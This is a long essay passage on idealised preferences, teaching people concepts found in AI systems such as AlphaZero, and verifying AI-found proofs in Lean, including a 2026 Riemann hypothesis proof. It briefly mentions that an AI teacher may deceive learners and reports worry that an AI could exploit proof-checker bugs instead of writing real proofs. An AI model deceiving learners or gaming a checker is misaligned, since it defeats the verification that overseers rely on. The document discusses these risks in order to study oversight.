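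One reply is to accept this and look for what the different versions have in common. Even if a person's possible future selves disagree about how to share a windfall, they may all agree that she shouldn't burn it. Yudkowsky makes a similar reply in his proposal. He calls the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish "spread", and says that where it is large, the AI should leave people's options open. This seems sensible, but it means the procedure won't answer some of the questions people most want answered.

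Someone also has to choose what the better-informed person is taught. Yudkowsky gives the extreme case of a six-month-old baby. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might find no wish to become an ordinary adult, because that plan comes from the baby's genes and parents and isn't yet in the baby's mind. This is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity as a whole rather than each individual alone. Counting is a milder example. A child learns a count list from other people, so a procedure that extrapolates her in isolation may never supply one, and adding one to the procedure already involves a choice about her upbringing.

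### Whether the taught person speaks for the original one

According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, all theories that base a person's good on her desires rest on the idea that the standards for judging her life must not be completely alien to her own goals. The standards of someone who knows everything might fail this condition. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by what she would want if fully informed is unworkable. One of his objections is that an advisor can compare two lives fairly only if she knows what each is like from the inside, and knowing about one can spoil the experience of the other. An advisor who has sampled every way of living can't experience Amish life as someone who has never known the alternatives does.

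Defenders of this definition can suppose that the better-informed advisor lives each life in turn and forgets the others while she does. But she has to remember them all at the end to compare them, and her memories of a simple life may not capture what it was like for someone who knew nothing else.

Learning to count seems to create only a mild form of this difficulty. An adult who learns to count can remember how she traded before, and she can still judge piles by eye.

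The philosopher L. A. Paul presents the problem from the point of view of someone who hasn't yet decided. She calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about and she can't know what it is like until she has it. Her best-known example is having a first child. A person can't decide whether to have one by imagining the outcome and asking whether she would like it. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

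A common reply is that someone considering an unfamiliar experience can ask people who have already had it. This helps more with counting than with parenthood, because a trader cares about what counting lets them do rather than how it feels. The Pirahã adults who asked for lessons could say why they wanted to count before they knew how.

Defining a person's values by what they would want if better informed gets harder when a new life also changes the standard they judge it by. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when that standard depends on unstable preferences. A woman might be glad she stayed in her village if she stayed, and glad she became a trader if she left. Her later approval can't show which choice was better for her, because she would approve either way. Approval can also result from the change itself, as it usually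 does after successful brainwashing.

Railton has a partial answer to this. In his theory, facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration and what he could learn to like, make things good for him. The advisor's wishes only reveal those facts, as a thermometer reveals a temperature without needing to resemble what it measures. Railton admits that making someone fully informed may disturb the interests it is supposed to measure, and says the theory needs some way to correct for this.

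This answer works well for means, such as what to drink when dehydrated or which pile to take. It is less clear what the advisor would measure when the question is what to want for its own sake. Zhuang (2025) argues that for such interests, a theory like Railton's either fails to explain why they should matter to the person or is circular.

The trader can check counting with a method she already accepts, which isn't true of many other changes. If a version of her who can count says that one pile has more nuts, she can pair off the nuts and see. After twenty such checks, she has good reason to trust the count even when the piles are in different villages and she can't pair them. A person who has learned new concepts speaks for her original self with more authority when some of her conclusions can pass tests that the original already understood, because the original then has more than her word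 to rely on.

### Refusing to learn

A person may not want a tool such as counting, just as the Pirahã have declined most of what outsiders have offered them. She might refuse to learn it, or she might refuse to let decisions be made for her based on what she would want if she had learned it. Only the second refusal matters for idealization, because a procedure doesn't have to teach her to count to work out what she would want if she could.

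Yudkowsky thinks refusal should be final among humans. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", others should accept his answer, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too eager to run other people's lives. He applies a different rule to the AI. If Fred's future self would predictably be horrified by a choice, that may outweigh what Fred says now.

His proposal gives people some say over how they are idealized. The AI asks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count before it asks what his extrapolated self would choose. But it is unclear which Fred should answer. If today's Fred decides, he can refuse the lessons that would show him his mistake. If the educated Fred decides, today's refusal counts only if he agrees with it. A third Fred could choose between the two, but then we would have to justify giving him the decision.

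Yudkowsky's most useful suggestion here is to treat an extrapolated self's warnings differently from its instructions. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He argues that this is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it now. As an extrapolated self grows more distant from the present person, its power to push her towards something should fade faster than its power to warn her off. He later decided that rules like this might belong in a finished system rather than its starting point, where they could make early mistakes hard to correct.

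If a better-informed self has more authority to warn than to instruct, a version of a woman who could count could warn her that a buyer has paid for seven sacks and taken eight, but would have much less authority to insist that she send her children to school. Warnings and instructions aren't always easy to separate, since "don't stay ignorant" is an instruction in the form of a warning. Still, the distinction protects a person from losses she would recognise without obliging her to become someone else.

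### Ants that have humans working for them

The trader's concepts fit her situation fairly well, since she knows what nuts are, what more means and what it is to be cheated. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers the case where the starting concepts hardly fit the available options. People can't give examples of options that no human could imagine, so he uses an analogy in which humans somehow work faithfully for ants and have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In seven short fictional memoirs, humans describe different versions of this arrangement.

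| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks the ants recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and colonies die out |
| Pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world freely, but help only with the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
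| Give the ants information without acting themselves | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways the ants recognise | They turn infected ants away, but may not develop a fungicide |
| Anything that leaves ant hills and their surroundings unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues about it, and builds spaceships |

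The last arrangement is an idealization procedure. The council has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members have given up asking the ants and interpret their behaviour instead, though they disagree about how to do this.

Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, because an ant that could understand space travel would have to be a very different creature. If the council instead gave the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants rather than the ants' wishes.

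Protecting the ants' existing concepts is no safer. In the sixth arrangement the ant hill is sacred, so the humans can never find out whether the ants would have accepted slightly different hills in exchange for new planets. A cherished concept may also fail to match anything real. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows ghosts don't exist has no obvious way to respect these people's wishes.

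The thought experiment strongly suggests that an idealization procedure can have nothing left to work from, but it doesn't show that people will ever be in the ants' position. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let humans keep extending what they understand, so that they could still usefully take part in decisions. But he sees no grounds for confidence, and points to how little intuitive grasp people have of quantum physics after a century. That example is open to Vlerick and Boudry's objection that a theory can be unintuitive and still within human reach. Conitzer also rules out any change to the human brain, which makes his comparison stricter than Yudkowsky's, where people may become smarter as part of the extrapolation.

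Adults without exact numbers are much closer to the people who advise them than ants are to humans. If a council for traders concluded that they would want fixed prices once they could count, it could teach some volunteers to count and ask them. It could also teach other volunteers in a different order, and treat the question as open if the answers depended on the order. The ants' council can never run this check. So the usefulness of an idealization procedure depends less on how far the ideal person is from the actual one than on whether real people can move at least part of the way toward that ideal and then say what they want.

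## Experiments in teaching people the concepts AI systems use

Someone who cannot count can learn from a person who can, but if an AI system uses a concept that no human has, no person can teach it. Researchers first have to establish that the concept exists, find it in the system's internal calculations and turn it into a lesson. A group at Google DeepMind has tried all three steps with chess, where programs have long been stronger than the best humans and can be used to check learners' answers.

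### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts

Much of what AI systems learn is familiar to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its neural network. The network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers fitted formulas that use these numbers to predict how strongly a position shows a given concept.

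But such networks may also use unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, where they describe what the network does as "alien". The drop is weak evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because a layer close to the final choice of move may have discarded information that the network no longer uses.

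Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. Their best-known example is move 37 of a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised top players, and Hewitt and his colleagues suggest that it reflected a general pattern nobody had thought of. One surprising move can't establish this, since a program may also find such a move by examining far more continuations than a person could.

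Some researchers propose inventing new words for machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling this "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that the machine's concept and the human one only overlap.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to describe a new concept at length using existing words, but argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" is combined in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good case for new words. But if a paragraph can convey the concept, people could have the thought without the word, so lacking the word causes only a resource limit.

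### Counting the properties of a network

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a stronger possibility. A language model might rely on distinctions for which "no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire". They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for foreign, and support the idea with an argument about infinite sets:

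1. Any description is a finite string of symbols, and someone could in principle arrange all such strings in one numbered list.
2. An idealised network has infinitely many internal states, because its activations can take any value on a continuous scale.
3. Any set of these states counts as a property, and Cantor proved that an infinite set has more subsets than a numbered list can hold.
4. So some properties of the network have no finite description.

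The argument is valid, but it applies equally to an untrained network with random settings. It also applies to the whole numbers. Most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, but people can still understand calculators because calculators don't use those sets. Pierucci and colleagues say that the argument concerns possible properties, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

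Real networks also have a finite number of states, as they acknowledge, so every property has a finite description, though it may be impossibly long. A tiny network of 40 units, each on or off, has about 1.1 trillion possible states. Specifying an arbitrary property means answering yes or no for each state, which takes about 137 gigabytes.

However, a trained model doesn't use arbitrary properties. Any distinction it makes results from its program and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A copy of these, with a note of where in the model to look, therefore describes the distinction completely. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the copy takes up about two gigabytes. So everything a real model represents has a finite description, and the infinite sets are irrelevant to the argument.

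Two gigabytes is still as much text as several thousand books, and nobody would learn a concept by reading that much. But whether a shorter explanation exists depends on the concept, and we can't find out by counting properties.

It is also unclear how strong the claim is meant to be. The introduction to *Xeno-Interpretability* contrasts these distinctions with ideas that people could understand once someone presented them. But the formal definition covers any distinction without an adequate counterpart among the concepts "available to human interpreters". A concept that people could learn next year would therefore meet the definition today. "Exactly seven" was similarly unavailable to some people until they borrowed a count list.

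### Finding a representation before knowing what it means

The more useful part of the paper distinguishes locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can say where it occurs in the network, when it is active and what happens if they change it. They have interpreted it when they can say what it means in human terms. Linguists could similarly record exactly when Pirahã speakers used the word *hói* while disagreeing about whether it meant "one" or "few".

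Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures with three features. The structure should recur reliably across many inputs. Strengthening or removing it should change the model's output in a specific way, and by more than random changes of the same size would. Attempts to label it should give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure is stable.

The paper describes a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the model could be tracking something more precise. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment.

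They also have an explanation for why researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models. Most methods begin with a human label, such as "refusal" or "truth", and search for something that matches. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but it isn't evidence that models also contain unfamiliar concepts.

The proposal's weakness is that a label can be inconsistent for several reasons. The structure may mix a few ordinary concepts, or nobody may have thought of the right description yet. Teaching is a better test, at least when it succeeds, because people who learn to apply a concept to new cases can grasp it, even if nobody can put it into words.

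### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment of this kind in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", and in practice require that one player can pass it to another and that it helps the second player solve a task.

To find positions where a concept AlphaZero had learned late in its training might matter, they compared two versions of the program. One was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so it would score about 61 percent against the other. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves.

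AlphaZero chooses a move partly by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected. They looked for a list of weights *v*, as many of them zero as possible, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation, *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. The list *v* represents the concept. It picks out something that the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality points the other way. (A list of nothing but zeros would also satisfy the formula, so the actual calculation has to exclude it.)

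This produced many candidates, but some were well-known ideas and others applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another program. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others.

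Students trained this way improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero did after thousands more rounds of playing against itself. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from activation patterns from AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns from games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27 percent of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

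The novelty filter measures what people play, so a concept that is rare in human games may still be one that people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people also play against an opponent's weaknesses.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles, though not all in the same form of chess. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

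| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

These percentages come from the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The journal version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a total of 16 puzzles better than 15.

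One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which allowed White, several moves later, to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Players normally consider this a bad trade, and it would have lost here if the pawn had not advanced.

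In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice beside its own king. The researchers describe the concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces. They had found the concept without fully interpreting it, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster still improved, solving none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

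If these grandmasters really did learn, they learned a concept that nobody had a word for. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people need a code for large exact numbers. The grandmasters could see the whole board, much as the Pirahã participants could see all the spools when they matched a plain row. They also already had a rich vocabulary for chess, and the ideas in these puzzles seem to be unusual combinations of familiar ones, such as sacrifices and exposed kings.

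### Learning a concept or learning to expect surprises

The overall improvement is probably not just luck. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The journal article overstates the certainty of the result by reporting a standard error of 0.12 for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and gains that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

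The researchers had to use different puzzles before and after the lesson, because players could have remembered the answers to repeated ones. They assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, so neither test was likely to be much easier. Any difference in difficulty makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it towards improvement.

The lack of a control group is more serious. The researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when the pupil was a program, but not when the pupils were people. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might conclude that the right answer is usually a quiet move that looks wrong, and start looking for such moves. That would improve the player's scores without any grasp of the individual concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas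 anyway.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With only four puzzles per concept before the lessons and four after, we would expect about this result if the lessons had raised the chance of a correct answer from 25 to 46 percent on every puzzle, whatever the concept. The results for individual concepts therefore can't show whether the players learned all the concepts about equally well or only learned what kind of move to expect.

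By the same calculation, about five of the 13 concepts should show no gain even if every lesson worked. The preprint discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, but such a failure is weak evidence of a conceptual limit. The players also had limited time and could not try out their own moves to see how AlphaZero would respond, which the researchers suggest for future lessons.

### New words that language models learn

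Chess players can learn from examples because each position has a move that AlphaZero rates best. A language model can answer the same request in many acceptable ways, so it is less obvious how to point to a concept inside one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried inventing words for this purpose in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model stores every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and left everything else unchanged. They gave the model questions that ended with a request using the new word, each paired with the kind of answer the word was meant to produce, such as a single sentence. They adjusted the word's numbers until the request produced answers like the examples. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an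 average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples.

They then asked the model what the new words meant. To check each explanation, they replaced the new word with it and looked at whether the answers changed in the same way. Summaries of the model's longer explanations worked nearly as well as the new words, closing 83 percent of the gap. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some made no sense to people.

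The oddest synonym Gemma offered for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16. A tiramisu recipe became little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word had a similar effect on Gemini, a larger Google model that was not part of the training. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

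Some of these synonyms may reflect the method's starting points more than machine concepts, because each new word began as a copy of an ordinary one. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for answers that often use "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

The form of the request may also shorten answers a little by itself, since even asking for a "detailed" answer made them slightly shorter than usual. But this can't fully explain the effect of "lack", because asking for a "record" answer left the number of sentences unchanged.

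The researchers also taught Gemma a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property that people would struggle to define. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time after learning the word, compared with 28 percent when it had only seen a few examples in the prompt. One model can therefore learn a standard from another without anyone translating it into human terms.

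None of these tests involved human learners. A person can type "lack" to get a short recipe without knowing why it works, much as a two-year-old can recite "seven" without knowing how many that is. A count list is also useful because its order helps learners work out what the later words mean, and an isolated new word has no such order. Before people could think with a word for a machine concept, they would need to practise telling which cases it fits.

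### Language models as teachers

A language model could provide that practice. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach people about the models themselves. The model would keep track of what the learner knows, choose suitable examples and set quizzes to find gaps. The paper imagines a talking version of AlphaZero that detects when a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play.

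They also suggest a better test than the one the grandmasters took. After the lessons, the learner would look at new positions and say whether a particular concept applies. This would test understanding of the concept separately from the ability to find the best move, which also depends on calculation. It would also identify learners who had only come to expect surprising moves, since they would say the concept applied even where it didn't.

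Using models as teachers has two main difficulties. A model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as fluent speakers often can't explain the grammar of their language. It may also deceive the people it teaches. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend other methods, such as direct inspection of a model's internal workings, when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive.

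Some researchers suggest developing lessons with language models as the pupils, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. This could easily mislead. Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did, although people would not have guessed the word's effect. A lesson that relies on such words might therefore work well on a simulated pupil but confuse a person.

### Michie's test

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a standard in the 1980s that avoids this problem. He distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner only improves its own performance. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner teaches people well enough that they perform better than if they had studied the same examples alone.

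The AlphaZero experiment lacked a comparison with people who study alone, which matters because explanations can do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) describes experiments in which people learned simple two-player games, some with the help of rules that a machine had worked out. The rules helped when they fell within a "cognitive window", which roughly means that people could absorb and apply them without too much effort. When the rules fell outside it, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. Someone who fails to learn a concept after such a lesson may therefore have been able to learn it from a simpler explanation, or without one.

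*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a problem-solving strategy by themselves with people given either explanations produced with a language model or short explanations by human experts. The language model's explanations scored higher for quality but did not improve learning. The experts' explanations helped only learners who had started with higher scores. This fits the idea that a lesson has to be just beyond what the pupil can already do, which is also why Schut and colleagues chose world champions.

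Researchers could apply Michie's test to AlphaZero's concepts fairly easily if they were willing to teach less accomplished players. They could give several hundred strong club players the same positions and equal time to study them. One group would see AlphaZero's solutions sorted by concept, another would see them in random order, and a third would see only the positions. All three groups would then try to solve new puzzles, including some where the surprising move is a mistake.

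If the group with sorted solutions did best, the players would have learned something about the individual concepts. If both groups that saw solutions did equally well on the ordinary puzzles but fell for the traps, those groups would have learned only to expect surprises. Giving grandmasters the same lessons later would show whether anything the club players learned was also new to the best human players.

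## Checking results without sharing the concepts behind them

A trader who can't count can still check a buyer's claim that two piles of nuts are equal by pairing off the nuts. Pairing needs no number words, as the Pirahã showed by matching visible rows of objects. She learns whether the claim is true without having the concept the buyer used to make it.

The buyer can even lay out the nuts in pairs himself, so that she only has to walk along the row and look at each pair. For this check to work, she has to see every nut, know that a leftover means the piles are unequal, and be sure these are the piles she cares about. She also can't learn from matching whether the price is fair.

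People who judge and correct what AI systems do are sometimes in the trader's position. They may be able to check a result that depends on concepts they don't have, if each step is simple enough to check and the result answers the question they meant to ask.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics suits this kind of oversight best. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. According to it, the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is one half. This limits how much the frequency of prime numbers can differ from what is expected.

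Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that a fixed set of logical rules allows each step. Nobody has to know why the proof works, just as the trader can check a row of pairs without knowing the total.

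A checker can also have bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being asked, but he built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

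Con-leche and several other independent checkers accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of them in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

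A few hours earlier, the Association for Human Mathematics had objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that nobody could claim to understand it. The certification answered the objection about correctness but not the one about understanding.

A checker is also useful when a proof fails. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never written Lean, thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he tried to formalise the last step with AI's help, he had to write down an assumption that his manuscript had used without proof. Roughly, he had inferred that a formula never gives a square number because the formula isn't the square of a polynomial. But t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial either, and when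 t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from the assumption, so Fukui knew exactly which claim he still had to prove.

### What people still have to read

The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone has to notice this, which requires understanding the theorem.

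A formal proof can also be correct but prove something other than the intended result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

The Riemann proof had an advantage here because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. Fukui recounts a problem with an early version of the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and had assigned one that nobody chose. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. The value was about −0.98,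 and the current statement excludes 1.

Definitions used only inside a proof matter much less. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines J. L. Nielsen's objection that some of these definitions in Alpöge's proof were trivially true. Even if Nielsen is right, they can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still has to derive a final statement that doesn't mention them. A mistake in the definition of the zeta function would be far more serious.

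People can rely on a proof that uses concepts they lack, but only if they understand the statement it proves. Sometimes mathematicians can translate the statement into more familiar terms. Sutherland connected the result to equivalent claims about whole numbers, including Jeffrey Lagarias's claim that the sum of a number's divisors never exceeds a certain limit. The divisors of 6, for example, add up to 12, and Lagarias's limit for 6 is about 12.8. Someone who has never heard of complex numbers can understand the claim that the sum always stays within the limit.

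Other statements are harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Reading them would be tedious but possible for an expert, taking about 28 hours at ten seconds a line.

### From 24 years to just over a month

Reading the original Riemann proof at the same speed would take about 24 years of 2,000 working hours each. Much shorter versions appeared within a week.

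| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 17,374,215 | 24 years |
| Volunteers' tidied version | 14,583,569 | 20 years |
| Lean community's main version | 478,591 | 8 months |
| Compact edition, code only | about 76,000 | 5 weeks |

The two short versions come from a rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compared the community's main version with the volunteers' tidied one. Only 47 of its 26,018 definitions and results matched. Deleting everything the main theorems don't depend on would have shortened the tidied version by only 2.8 percent. Most of the reduction in length therefore came from finding a better way to write the proof, not from cutting unused parts.

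Alpöge wrote that most of the original was probably unnecessary, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). So its length of 17 million lines is weak evidence of how complicated a proof of the hypothesis has to be. The length was a resource limit, and the rewrite reduced it by a factor of more than 200.

Ten seconds a line is an assumption, and shorter proofs may have denser lines. If each line of the compact edition took ten times as long, reading it would take about a year, still much less than 24 years. But a person could read every line without understanding the proof, just as someone can follow each step of a count without grasping how counting works. According to the rewrite's documentation, "No mathematician has read it through".

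### Understanding debt

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. Mathematicians can establish the truth without closing this gap, but they still need to close it because, as he puts it, "methods only travel through minds". The proof repeatedly uses an operation called a theta lift, and until someone understands why a long chain of theta lifts works, nobody can deliberately apply the idea to another problem.

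Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, gives a simpler example. Anyone can check that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one by one. But if you write the list forwards, then backwards underneath, each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. Two copies of the list therefore add up to 10,100, and one adds up to 5,050. The second method shows why the answer is right, and it works just as well for the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

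The history of mathematics suggests that such explanations can matter more than the result. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, recalls Abel's proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois later explained this through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, imagines a machine producing an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover the ideas that made the real proof important.

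These examples give good reasons to want explanations, but they don't show that only humans can use a method. If an AI system can apply theta lifts to the next problem, the method can spread without any human understanding it. The lack of an explanation would then matter mainly to people who want to understand the results or have to decide what to do with them.

Mathematicians almost immediately began working towards a proof that people could follow. Three days after the certification, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen claims that it does not prove. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves one bound unproved. This is fast progress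 for twelve days, but the missing pieces could contain most of the difficulty.

Mathematicians get little credit for explaining somebody else's theorem, so Park suggests "comprehension residencies" that would pay them to reconstruct and simplify important machine-made proofs. Residents would produce explanations instead of new results.

### Whether some proofs will stay unreadable

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) expects AI systems to soon produce proofs that no human could follow in a lifetime. He wrote this before the Riemann proof but after OpenAI had released a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, backed by 616,000 lines of Lean. He thinks people could probably still read the fluid-flow proof. But training an AI system to satisfy a proof checker does not reward it for making proofs readable.

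Developers could at least partly change this incentive by rewarding shorter proofs in training, since a computer can easily measure length. The Riemann rewrite shows how much room for improvement there can be. Readability is harder to measure, because a short proof can still be obscure.

Some theorems also have no short proof. No formula can calculate, from the length of any theorem, a limit that its shortest proof will never exceed. If there were such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all statements.

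This argument has the same weakness as the one about a network's infinitely many properties. It proves that unreadable theorems exist but doesn't show that anyone will care about them. The Riemann hypothesis seemed like it might be one that people care about for five days, until the rewrite appeared. One case can't settle the matter, but it is some reason to wait for serious attempts to compress a proof before calling it unreadable.

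### When a system reports what people would believe

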